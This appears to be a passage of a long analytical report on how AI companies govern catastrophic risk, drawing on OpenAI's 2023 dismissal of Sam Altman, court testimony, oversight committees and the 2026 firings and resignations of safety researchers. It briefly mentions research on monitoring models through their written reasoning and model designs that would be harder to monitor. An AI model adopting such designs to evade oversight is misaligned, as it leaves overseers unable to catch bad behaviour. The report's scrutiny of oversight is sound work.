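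Leaders' public statements are a poor guide to which of them would hold back. Fudenberg and Koh note that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slowing AI development in September 2026, and that Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis soon voiced support. Bueno de Mesquita points out that firms may want common rules because these relieve them of the pressure to sacrifice safety. Self-interested leaders could therefore make the same public statements as conscientious ones.

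Competition probably explains much of how AI companies manage catastrophic risk. Anthropic weakened its pause pledge in 2026 without having had a boardroom crisis like OpenAI's. But if competition explained everything, companies facing the same rivals would manage the risk equally well, so any lasting difference between them would count against the objection. The objection is also not reassuring, because it implies that all the leading companies may be managing the risk badly.

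### Open companies show more conflict

Outsiders learn of a dispute only if someone objects and word gets out. A company whose staff argue openly can therefore look more troubled than one whose staff are afraid to speak. Similarly, a hospital ward with many reported errors may have staff who report errors more honestly. A company with no known disputes may also not have faced any hard decisions yet. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI said in June 2026 that Anthropic was untested in this way.

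If badly managed companies keep more of their disputes secret, news of a dispute can be evidence of good management. Suppose, for illustration, that serious disputes over safety occur at 40% of badly managed companies and 20% of well-managed ones, and that 30% of the disputes at badly managed companies become public, compared with 80% at well-managed ones. Outsiders then hear of a dispute at 12% of the badly managed companies and 16% of the well-managed ones. The likelihood ratio for bad management is 0.75, so news of a dispute should make an observer slightly less suspicious of the company.

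A company can also have few governance disputes because its board is weak. Broughman and Wansley report that the venture capitalists who backed FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, did not take board seats and did not know that the company was stealing billions of dollars from its customers. At the office rental company WeWork, the board went along with the founder's self-dealing. Investors have less power to object than they once had. Between 2002 and 2017, the share of start-up boards they controlled after the first major funding round fell from 37% to 10%.

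Visible conflict is not always a sign of openness, however. OpenAI's former exit agreements became a public scandal because they discouraged criticism. A company probably tolerates dissent if staff object in writing, managers answer them and the objectors keep their jobs. Dismissals and gag clauses suggest that it does not.

Observers can also give more weight to evidence that companies do not control, such as court records and the findings of independent evaluators. To address Achiam's point, they should instead compare companies only after those companies have faced similar decisions. For example, they could look at what each company did when a valuable model failed a safety test shortly before its planned release.

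### How much a dispute should change an observer's mind

The objections apply more strongly to some disputes than to others. The table compares a boardroom fight of any kind with a case in which managers tell colleagues or directors that a product has safety approvals it lacks. All the percentages are illustrative. The observer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the company manages catastrophic risk badly.

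| What the observer learns | Frequency at badly managed companies | Frequency at well-managed companies | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There was a boardroom fight | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 60% |
| There was no boardroom fight | 70% | 80% | 0.875 | 47% |
| Managers misreported safety approvals | 20% | 4% | 5 | 83% |
| Someone alleges that they did | 14% | 6.8% | 2.1 | 67% |

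The misreporting is more informative than boardroom fights, even though it is rarer. The absence of a fight is barely informative, so it should not reassure anyone much.

Outsiders usually have only an allegation as evidence. The last row assumes that allegations emerge at half of the companies where managers misreported approvals and at 5% of those where they did not. Even this low rate of false allegations cuts the likelihood ratio from 5 to about 2.

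The ratio of 5 is a guess. Misreporting a safety approval seems harder to explain innocently than a fight over control, but if competition pushes well-managed companies to misreport too, the ratio could be much lower. If they did so 10% of the time instead of 4%, the ratio would be 2, and even a proven case would raise the probability only to 67%.

### Sorting disputes by what they touch

Much of the disagreement may disappear once people stop treating all governance disputes as the same kind of evidence. A critic of OpenAI and someone skeptical of such evidence can agree that falsifying a safety approval is alarming and that a fight over shares usually is not. They need a way to sort disputes that does not depend on whose side they are on. No standard method exists, but three categories would cover most cases.

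A dispute involves safety information if someone allegedly withheld, delayed or falsified facts about a model's dangers, safeguards or approvals, and the people denied those facts needed them to do their jobs. The motive does not matter. Threats against people who might report a problem also count.

A dispute involves safety decisions if it is about whether to develop or release a model, which safeguards to require, or who has the power and resources to decide. A researcher's dismissal counts if one reason for it was the researcher's objection to such a decision. An honest disagreement over a release also counts, but it is weaker evidence of bad management because careful people can disagree about ambiguous results. The disagreement is more serious if leaders break their own rules or punish the people who objected.

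Everything else is an ordinary governance dispute. A dispute that begins over money can stop being ordinary if it ends with the removal of directors who oversee safety.

Large disputes usually involve several allegations, and an observer should classify each one separately. Altman's dismissal, for example, involved very different kinds of complaints. Where possible, the observer should rely on documents and testimony rather than on what the participants say the dispute was about. The observer should also classify the allegations before looking at how well the company manages risk, because otherwise the halo effect could make every quarrel at a disliked company seem to be about safety.

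The table applies these criteria to several cases.

| Event | What it touches | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's alleged deception of colleagues about a product's safety testing requirements | Safety information | If true, colleagues had false information about what the product had to pass |
| OpenAI's board learning of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, as Toner reports | Safety decisions | Directors cannot review a release they do not know about |
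| OpenAI's former exit agreements | Safety information | They gave people who knew about problems a financial reason to keep quiet |
| Musk's bid for OpenAI | Neither | It concerned ownership, though a sale could have changed who oversaw safety |
| The co-founders' departures from xAI | Unknown | Public accounts do not establish why each of them left |

The ChatGPT case is debatable. Someone who considers the original ChatGPT harmless might call its launch an ordinary business matter, but judging whether a release was harmless was part of the board's job. The xAI cases should stay unclassified until more evidence appears. Fortune reported that one departing co-founder promised to remain close "as a friend of the team," but people often leave politely regardless of their reasons.

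Sorting the disputes would not settle how much weight to give ordinary governance disputes. Supporters of the character claim will still see them as evidence of a leader's character. But Mischel and Peake found a correlation of about 0.1 between conduct in different situations. If the warning sign and the outcome each occur half the time, that correlation would give a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2, enough to raise a 50% suspicion to 55%.

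## Case evidence on board oversight: the dismissal and return of Sam Altman at OpenAI

OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023 is probably the best-documented governance dispute at any AI company. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, later sued the company, alleging that it had abandoned its nonprofit purpose. Lawyers in that case questioned most of the people involved in the dismissal under oath, and the testimony helps show which of the directors' complaints concerned safety.

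This case uses whether OpenAI's board and safety reviews worked as intended as a limited substitute for how well the company manages catastrophic risk. A company can skip a review and still release a harmless model, and nobody has shown that the models in this dispute could have caused a catastrophe.

### From the memo to Altman's return

By the autumn of 2023, OpenAI's board had six members. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The independent directors were Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora. In an October 2025 deposition (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*), Sutskever testified that for at least a year he had considered removing Altman, but that he did not think it feasible until several directors left and Altman's friends no longer had a clear majority.

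In October 2023 Toner co-published a paper that rated Anthropic's approach to safety above OpenAI's. According to Fortune, Toner says Altman responded by lying to other directors to push her off the board while they were already discussing whether to dismiss him. Sutskever testified that he found it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish the paper, and that at one point he supported asking Toner to leave.

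Sutskever had meanwhile told the three independent directors about his own concerns, and they asked him for supporting screenshots. He wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and sent it to them as a disappearing email. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear."

The four directors dismissed Altman on November 17 and removed Brockman as chairman. In its announcement (OpenAI, 2023), the board referred to "a deliberative review process" and said Altman had made the directors' job harder by not being "consistently candid" with them. It gave no examples.

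Brockman quit the same day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive and soon tried to rehire Altman, as Fortune (2023) reported. The directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. They also held a call with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever recalled that he opposed the idea and that the other directors were "a lot more supportive." Practical obstacles soon ended the talks.

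OpenAI's executives warned the board that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned. According to Sutskever's testimony, Toner replied that the company's destruction would be consistent with OpenAI's mission, and he disagreed. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Sutskever signed too, and later said he was trying to save the company. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that Microsoft had made plans to hire Altman and his staff but had not demanded his return (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

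On November 21 the board agreed to bring Altman back as chief executive. Toner and McCauley left the board, Sutskever lost his seat, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined the board.

These events count heavily against the simplest form of the structure claim. On paper, OpenAI's board was unusually strong. Half of the directors were independent and held no shares, and a majority of the board could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors. Four of the six directors dismissed Altman, but he returned five days later. The board's legal power was of little use once the staff and the largest investor could ruin the company by leaving. Employees also had money at stake, because a planned share sale would have let them cash out at a valuation of about $86 billion. But many may have objected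 simply because the directors would not explain their decision.

### Who knew what at first hand

The most important evidence about safety is Murati's video testimony, played at the trial in May 2026. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the Deployment Safety Board, an internal panel that reviewed models before release. Asked if Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, 2026). Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, then the general counsel, and found that his account and Altman's were "not the same thing" (Shopifreaks, *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath*, 2026).

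Murati's account is first-hand, since she heard Altman's statement and checked it herself. She also runs a competing AI company, which may bias her against OpenAI. Altman testified that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). He attributed some of the conflict with the board to misunderstandings and said he had not been trying to deceive the directors.

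Sutskever's memo mostly repeats Murati's account, so it provides little independent corroboration. Every screenshot in its section on the same episode, which concerned the model GPT-4 Turbo, came from Murati, and Sutskever never asked Kwon about it. Under questioning, he said he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety panel or whether Altman had wanted it to. The memo also included a claim that Altman had lost an earlier job, at the start-up investor Y Combinator, for similar behavior. Sutskever heard this from Murati, who was passing on a conversation with another executive. He did not withdraw the memo's conclusions, but said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge."

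Sutskever was also looking for evidence to support a conclusion he had already reached. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) describes about a year of collecting material. However, he had a strong financial reason not to damage OpenAI, since he estimated his stake at about $7 billion.

At the trial, Musk's lawyer cited seven former OpenAI officials who had called Altman untrustworthy, according to DW. The strength of this evidence depends on how many of them were relying on the same source. If an observer gives an allegation a 50% chance of being true, and each witness is twice as likely to support a true allegation as a false one, three independent witnesses would raise the probability to 89%. If two of them were only repeating the third, it would rise to 67%.

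Some of the testimony was clearly independent of Murati's. McCauley described receiving Altman's reports as a director and said the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra. Toner testified about a pattern in Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight." Both lost their seats in the dispute and so are not neutral witnesses, but they could judge for themselves whether Altman's reports to the board were accurate.

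Much of the other evidence comes from unnamed sources. In March 2025 Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal reported that in late 2022 Altman told the board that a safety panel had approved three contested features of the then-unreleased GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that the panel had approved only one. Lawyers later read two other sentences from Hagey's article to Sutskever, who had not spoken to her. He confirmed that he had waited for a change in the board's balance. The article also claimed that he had expected employees to cheer the dismissal, but he said he had not expected them to feel strongly either way. The article's account of the GPT-4 features deserves roughly the same trust, since it was right that Sutskever had waited but somewhat wrong about what he expected.

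The trial settled none of this. The jury sided with OpenAI within two hours, after the defense argued that Musk had sued too late (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026). Whether Altman had misled his directors was a side issue. According to Wang, the judge had also barred discussion of existential threats from AI, so jurors heard a lot about review procedures but little about the dangers they were meant to catch.

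### Which complaints concerned safety

The table sorts the main complaints using the criteria for safety information, safety decisions and ordinary governance disputes.

| Complaint | What it touches | Best public evidence | Reply or gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman told Murati that lawyers had excused GPT-4 Turbo from safety review | Safety information | Murati's sworn, first-hand testimony | Altman denies being dishonest; public testimony does not establish whether the model skipped review |
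| Altman told the board that a panel had approved three GPT-4 features when it had approved one | Safety information | Hagey's report, from unnamed sources | No sworn account of the episode has become public |
| Altman gave directors inaccurate accounts of OpenAI's safety processes | Safety information | Toner's named account in a 2024 podcast | Taylor and Summers reject Toner's account in general terms |
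| Altman did not tell directors that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund | Ordinary | Toner's named account | OpenAI said the arrangement was temporary and that he had no financial interest in the fund |
| Altman lied to directors in order to remove Toner | Ordinary | Toner's named account | Sutskever also supported asking her to leave at one point |
| Altman set executives against one another | Ordinary | Sworn testimony from Murati and Sutskever | Much of Sutskever's evidence came from Murati |
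| Altman backed an energy deal with Helion, a fusion company in which he had invested | Ordinary | Sworn testimony from former director Shivon Zilis | He disclosed his interest and did not vote |

The attempt to remove Toner is the hardest to classify. Her paper compared the safety practices of AI companies, and her departure would have left the board with one fewer director likely to press managers about safety. But the dispute was over whether a director should criticize the company in public, and no safety decision depended on it.

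The Startup Fund would matter more to someone who accepts the character claim. If Altman let directors believe he had no financial interest in OpenAI's affairs while he owned the fund, they had reason to check his other statements. But this would not be direct evidence of how OpenAI tested its models.

According to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026), Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for AGI, testified that Microsoft had released GPT-4 in India through Bing before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. This episode falls between categories because it involved a safety decision, but Microsoft made the release. Hagey reported that the independent directors learned of the release from an employee in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting in which Altman had not mentioned it. If so, OpenAI's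 part in the failure was not informing its directors.

In these episodes, someone caught the problem through a second source. Murati checked with Kwon, Toner asked for paperwork, and a director happened to hear from an employee. The episodes support the warning-sign argument's first mechanism, that a misled board cannot act, and the remedy of giving directors their own sources. But they don't show how many inaccurate statements went unchecked.

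### The case that safety was not the reason

The people who looked into the dismissal soon afterward did not think a disagreement over safety had caused it. Shear posted on X that he had asked about the board's reasons before taking the job, and that the directors had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety." Shear had publicly worried about AI risk and favored slowing development, so he had little to gain from denying that safety was the reason.

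The law firm WilmerHale conducted the most thorough inquiry. According to OpenAI, Taylor and Summers formed a committee to oversee it and chose the firm after interviewing several. WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or the company's finances. It also found that the directors had acted within their powers, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal."

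WilmerHale also criticized the directors for acting quickly, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond. That is hard to reconcile with the "deliberative review process" described in their announcement, and Sutskever's testimony supports the firm's criticism. He called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. His memo had suggested several people for the directors to interview, but he did not know if anyone had interviewed them.

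Taylor and Summers answered Toner and McCauley in The Economist in May 2024. They wrote that Altman had been "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact with the company, and that the former directors had given WilmerHale ample input. They also disputed the significance of ChatGPT's launch, which Toner says the board learned about from Twitter. They pointed out that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project and that it ran on GPT-3.5, which had already been available for more than eight months. This is a good reply to the claim that the launch was dangerous, but a weaker one to the complaint that nobody told the directors.

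The WilmerHale finding is about why the directors acted. The published summary leaves open whether Altman misled anyone about a safety review. If a director caught a chief executive overstating what a safety panel had approved, the director might stop trusting the executive even while thinking the product harmless. A lawyer could accurately record that as a loss of trust rather than a concern about product safety.

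McCauley testified that she doubted whether the board was really overseeing the business at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher." Wang reports that Sutskever told the court Altman's conduct did not favor a safe environment for developing AI. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) describes directors who took the internal memos as proof that Altman could not be trusted with "the future of humanity." These directors seem to have been worried about future models more than about any product on sale in 2023. But by the time they spoke, the dismissal had failed, and they had an interest in presenting its purpose as serious.

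A full account of WilmerHale's findings might resolve the disagreement, but OpenAI has released only a summary, and the public record does not establish whether a fuller report exists. OODAloop (2024) refers to an investigation report that OpenAI chose not to publish, while OpenAI's summary mentions only that the lawyers briefed the committee several times. In November 2023, Shear had promised to hire an independent investigator to produce a full report within 30 days.

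Companies often keep legal advice private, and Musk's lawyers would probably have sought a written report. Sutskever, whom WilmerHale interviewed, said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers. But both had joined the board under the agreement that returned Altman to his job, and a finding against him would have reopened a crisis that had nearly destroyed the company. Without the underlying evidence, outsiders cannot check the conclusion the two directors reached in this dispute about candor.

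### OpenAI's oversight bodies since 2023

Altman rejoined the board in March 2024 along with three new directors, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo. The new directors had run or advised large organizations, including the Gates Foundation, Sony and Instacart, but none came from AI safety research. Campbell testified that she worried they lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. OpenAI also tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and opened an anonymous whistleblower hotline, which gave employees a better way to reach the directors. Simo gave up her supervisory role on the board in 2025 to run OpenAI's applications business under Altman.

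The board created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, less than two weeks after Jan Leike's resignation. Taylor chaired it and Altman was a member, so the chief executive sat on the body meant to check his safety decisions. That September Altman left the committee, and Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, replaced Taylor as chair. OpenAI said the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with its safety concerns.

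This was a real improvement in independence and expertise, and Christiano's arrival in 2026 added further expertise. The change did less to improve access to information. Under the 2024 arrangement, OpenAI's managers briefed the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases. A committee that relies on those briefings depends on management for information, much as the directors did in 2023, unless it uses its power to demand reports and question staff directly.

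The dispute over OpenAI's restructuring, completed in October 2025, was mostly about money. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid $1,500 an hour, testified that the nonprofit had given up significant value without properly assessing what it got in return. Microsoft's lawyer replied that the nonprofit held a stake worth about $200 billion and asked what part of its mission it could not afford. The agreement with California's attorney general matters more for safety oversight, because OpenAI can no longer quietly abolish the committee's right to stop a release.

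Taylor chairs the boards of both the nonprofit and the business it controls. That may help the two boards coordinate, but it also means he helps run the board of the business he is responsible for checking on the nonprofit's behalf. Kolter's exclusion from the business's board is therefore a useful safeguard.

The chief executive still has broad formal power over safety reviews. OpenAI introduced the Safety Advisory Group in December 2023, a month after Altman's return, but the 2025 *Preparedness Framework* allows the chief executive to decide without it. If Murati's account is right, Altman said in 2023 that a model could bypass review because the lawyers had approved it. A chief executive would no longer need to give that justification, though the directors could still reverse the decision if they heard about it in time.

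### How much one company's history can prove

A single case can show that a mechanism is possible. This one showed that a board with full legal authority can fail to make a chief executive's dismissal last. There is also sworn testimony, from Murati about a fellow executive and from Toner and McCauley about the board, to support the claim that a chief executive can keep directors from learning what they need to know about safety reviews, though Altman disputes that he deceived anyone.

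The case cannot provide a likelihood ratio, because OpenAI is only one company and observers disagree about whether it manages catastrophic risk well. Comparing OpenAI with other AI companies is also hard, because few have had their executives' private messages read out in court. Anthropic and Google DeepMind may look better on this measure because their leaders behave better, or because they have not had to disclose similar messages.

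The evidence of bad governance also overlaps with the outcome it is supposed to predict. A false statement about a safety approval is both bad governance and a failure to manage risk, so finding both at OpenAI in 2023 does not show that one predicts the other. Showing that would require linking the conduct of 2023 to something measured separately and later, such as the quality of testing in 2025. But by then OpenAI had different directors and new review rules, and many of the staff involved had left, so any link would be hard to attribute to Altman's earlier conduct.

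Hindsight makes the problem worse. Most of the detailed public accounts date from after the dismissal, when each participant had a decision to defend. Readers who know about OpenAI's 2026 incidents may also find the early signs clearer than they were. Whatever its faults as an investigation, Sutskever's memo is valuable because he wrote it before anyone knew how the dispute would end. In a fairer test, raters would see the 2023 evidence without the company's name and predict specific safety practices two years later. They would do the same for companies whose boards never dismissed anyone.

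## Evidence from insiders: resignations, firings and staff surveys

The directors who dismissed Altman depended on managers for most of what they knew. Researchers and engineers see the safety work itself, including how long a team had to test a model, whether it got the computing power it asked for, and how managers reacted when someone suggested a delay. Outsiders who rely on staff testimony are using employees' opinions as a proxy for how well a company manages catastrophic risk. Those opinions are better informed than most proxies, but nobody has tested whether the companies with the most worried staff have the weakest safeguards.

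### Why insiders' accounts need adjusting

People who resign over safety are usually more worried than the colleagues who stay, so anyone relying on their statements will probably overestimate how alarmed the average employee is. Those who stay have reasons to judge the company generously, since they have chosen to keep working there and many own shares in it. Kokotajlo risked his equity to speak freely, but few people will do the same.

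According to *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), some critics suspect the opposite bias and say that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the danger of their products to raise their valuations and invite regulation that favors large incumbents. Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's work on preparing for AGI, left in October 2024 partly because warnings about AI "are often dismissed as hype when they come from industry" (Fortune, 2024). Hype is a plausible motive for saying that AI is frighteningly powerful, but it doesn't explain well why people would call their own employer careless, since that is unlikely to attract customers.

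Rivalry is another reason for caution, since several of OpenAI's critics now run or work for competitors. Even a well-placed insider may know one team firsthand and the rest of the company through gossip. Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist, yet much of his memo about Altman repeated what Murati had told him.

Confidentiality agreements also stop employees from sharing the details that would let anyone check a warning. VandeHei and Allen admit that the warnings they report are "impossible to validate or appraise." An outsider often cannot tell whether an employee has no evidence or has evidence but may not share it.

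### The 2024 departures from OpenAI

Jan Leike and Sutskever led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on ways to control AI systems smarter than humans. Both left in May 2024. Leike said that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products" (Goldman, 2024, *OpenAI's week of chaos has reopened a festering wound*).

In July 2023 OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. Fortune later reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received anything close to this and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests. The exact amount it received is not public. OpenAI was growing very fast, and other teams may also have been short of computing power, but a broken promise about specific safety resources gives outsiders better evidence than a general complaint about a company's culture.

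Altman and Brockman responded to the questions raised by Leike's departure in a joint post that pointed to OpenAI's record of warning about AGI and said the company had helped pioneer the science of assessing AI for catastrophic risks (Brockman, in *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*). Daniel Newman, an industry analyst, told Goldman that some of OpenAI's troubles were common in start-ups growing so quickly. Dozens of employees continued to work on safety, which Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher who resigned that month, acknowledged in her farewell note. But she warned that technology companies can weaken critics by dividing them.

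Several former OpenAI employees described tighter control over what researchers could publish. Kokotajlo told Fortune about a "chilling effect" on research into the risks of AGI and about the growing influence of the company's communications and lobbying staff. Brundage also complained of increasing limits on his publications. Tom Cunningham, an economist who left later, wrote to colleagues that his team was becoming a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company, according to Windows Central. Jason Kwon, by then OpenAI's chief strategy officer, rejected the criticism. Cunningham worked on economics rather than catastrophic risk. But because the three men did different work and left at different times, their agreement is more persuasive than several accounts that all go back to one witness. Their accounts bear mainly on what OpenAI lets outsiders know, and only indirectly on how carefully it tests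 its models.

OpenAI's exit agreements made testimony from insiders scarcer. They barred departing employees from ever criticizing the company and from revealing that the agreements existed. OpenAI dropped the restriction in May 2024, within days of it becoming public, and released most former employees from it. Silence from people who left before then is almost no evidence of how satisfied they were. When current and former employees published *A Right to Warn* that June, about half of the signers still withheld their names (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024), which suggests that the contracts were not the only thing they feared.

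### The October 2026 firings

On October 1, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization (Bot Mutiny, *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing*, 2026). They were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. All three had worked on AI safety for years, Korbak at Anthropic, Wang at the UK government's AI Security Institute, and Balesni at Apollo Research, an independent evaluator he had co-founded.

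Korbak and Balesni had helped OpenAI investigate the Hugging Face breach. They also worked on monitorability, or how well people can catch a model's bad behavior by reading its written reasoning. Wang had coined the term "pacing" for a deliberate slowdown in AI development, and 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition that used it.

The table lists what each of them did, the reason each says OpenAI gave, and their reply. It draws on the letter by Korbak and colleagues, their posts as quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), and *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026).

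| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Reason reportedly given | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Studied monitorability; was METR's technical contact for the breach investigation | How he had communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing the rules during the investigation |
| Wang | Co-led work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough | Access to an executive's email | She had the access for recruiting and had asked for its removal; she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes |
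| Balesni | Tested models for misalignment; sought commitments from several companies to keep models monitorable | Speaking too much to outside safety organizations | Directors and top executives knew of the work; he consulted his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing material |

OpenAI's public explanation was much less specific. It initially said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures." On October 9, the day after they published their letter, it said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not link the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak says he heard the METR explanation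 in person but never received it in writing.

The three also responded to rumors. They denied leaking a story, published by The Information a month earlier, about model designs at OpenAI that would be harder to monitor, and said it had damaged their own efforts to get companies to limit such designs. They also said nobody at OpenAI had ever raised with them an allegation about a shared board-level memo.

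As of October 9, OpenAI had not disclosed what information the researchers shared, who received it or which rules they broke. It may have had good reasons, since employers rarely publish personnel files and the information might be sensitive. The researchers' account also leaves gaps. They published a narrative but not the messages in question. Their central denial is that they do not believe they ever dealt with outsiders beyond "the mandates of our jobs," which they could sincerely believe even if they had broken a rule.

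### What each version would imply

If OpenAI's version is right, the firings are weak evidence of how it treats dissent. A company has to control information about its models' weaknesses, partly because attackers could use it, and a well-run safety program might dismiss people who shared it carelessly. If the researchers are right, OpenAI fired three people for safety work that had become inconvenient. Balesni believes they lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term corporate interests. That would strongly support the conduct claim, because one of the three was a main link between the company and an independent evaluator, and directors need such links to learn what managers leave out.

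Both sides may also be telling the truth as they see it. The researchers say internal policies were "being developed in real time" during the breach investigation, while OpenAI says its policies were clear. If managers set the rules after the event, the firings would be evidence of poor procedures instead of retaliation. That would still be a governance failure, because staff who can't tell which conversations are allowed will probably have fewer of them, whatever the managers intended.

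An invented example shows how much the missing facts about why a researcher was fired can matter. In this example, 6% of AI companies fire safety researchers for real misconduct in a given year, whether or not they manage catastrophic risk well. Another 2% of the well-managed companies and 10% of the badly managed ones fire them for dissent. An outsider who doesn't know the reasons sees firings at 8% of well-managed companies and 16% of badly managed ones, a likelihood ratio of 2. If the outsider initially thought there was a one-in-three chance that a company was badly managed, a firing would raise that to 50%. Proof that the firing was for dissent would raise it to 71%, and proof of misconduct would leave it at 33%.

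Koch, writing with two other people who have been AI insiders or help them, stresses the timing. On September 12, Altman had called employee-like access for independent evaluators "a great idea", and two days before news of the firings, Brockman had signed a White House accord that included a commitment to outside evaluation. All three writers campaign for whistleblowers, so they have a side in the dispute. The sequence looks bad for OpenAI, but its managers could favor formal access for evaluators while objecting to informal sharing by employees. The fired researchers feared OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext for ending its work with METR, but in November it agreed to let METR work inside the company.

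OpenAI fired the safety researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 over alleged leaking, officially for sharing a brainstorming document with outside researchers. He says he was told that he would only have received a warning if he had not also sent the board a memo criticizing the company's security (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI #8*). OpenAI has said his concerns did not lead to his departure. In early 2026 it fired a senior safety executive who had opposed a plan for erotic content on ChatGPT. The company accused her of sexual discrimination against a colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false" (KFGO, *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*).

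In all three cases, the fired safety employee had objected to something or worked closely with outsiders, and OpenAI gave a different reason for the firing. The repetition makes coincidence somewhat less likely. However, safety staff at these companies routinely raise objections as part of their work, so almost any who are fired will have objected to something. A fair comparison needs the number who objected and kept their jobs, which no company publishes.

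### Two resignations in the autumn of 2026

Jacob Coxon, who worked on the early stages of training models, resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. He had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic over three years, and he wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly." According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he considered the companies' safety work inadequate under competitive pressure, though he did not call it fake. He said that researchers who saw the hazards carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped. He also said he was leaving the industry, so a wish to help a new employer does not explain his criticism.

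Two senior colleagues still at Anthropic publicly backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another research lead, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more concerned.

There is no public sign that Anthropic punished Hubinger or Marks, but their cases differ too much from the firings at OpenAI to be strong evidence that Anthropic tolerates dissent better. Coxon resigned, and nobody accused him of mishandling information. Hubinger and Marks agreed with him about the danger of AI, but not necessarily that their employer was irresponsible. Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown the same month, so they were hardly defying him. OpenAI's staff also voiced similar doubts without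 losing their jobs. Hours before Coxon's resignation, OpenAI's vice-president of research, Aidan Clark, wrote that for the first time he was asking himself "if things are moving too fast" (Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026)). A company's response to an employee who publicly opposed a particular release would be much better evidence of its tolerance for dissent.

Coxon's accusation also fits the competition argument at least as well as the warning-sign argument. He accused both of his employers, even though their governance and recent histories are quite different.

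David Robinson's criticism was more specific to OpenAI. In three and a half years there, he had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches (The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026)), so he was unusually well placed to compare what the company knew with what it published. In an essay for The Atlantic on October 3, he argued that OpenAI's method of releasing models, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards "guarantees periodic failures" (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026)). Those failures become larger as models become more capable. He did not accuse OpenAI of falsifying the safety reports.

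*OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Robinson described his former colleagues as smart people who "try to make good choices." His evidence therefore favors safety culture over bad character as an explanation. It also counts against the structure claim, since the company had a safety committee, an advisory group and a published framework throughout his last year. OpenAI replied that it was tightening the security of its research and testing systems, using more outside testers and improving live monitoring.

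### Whistleblowing rules in practice

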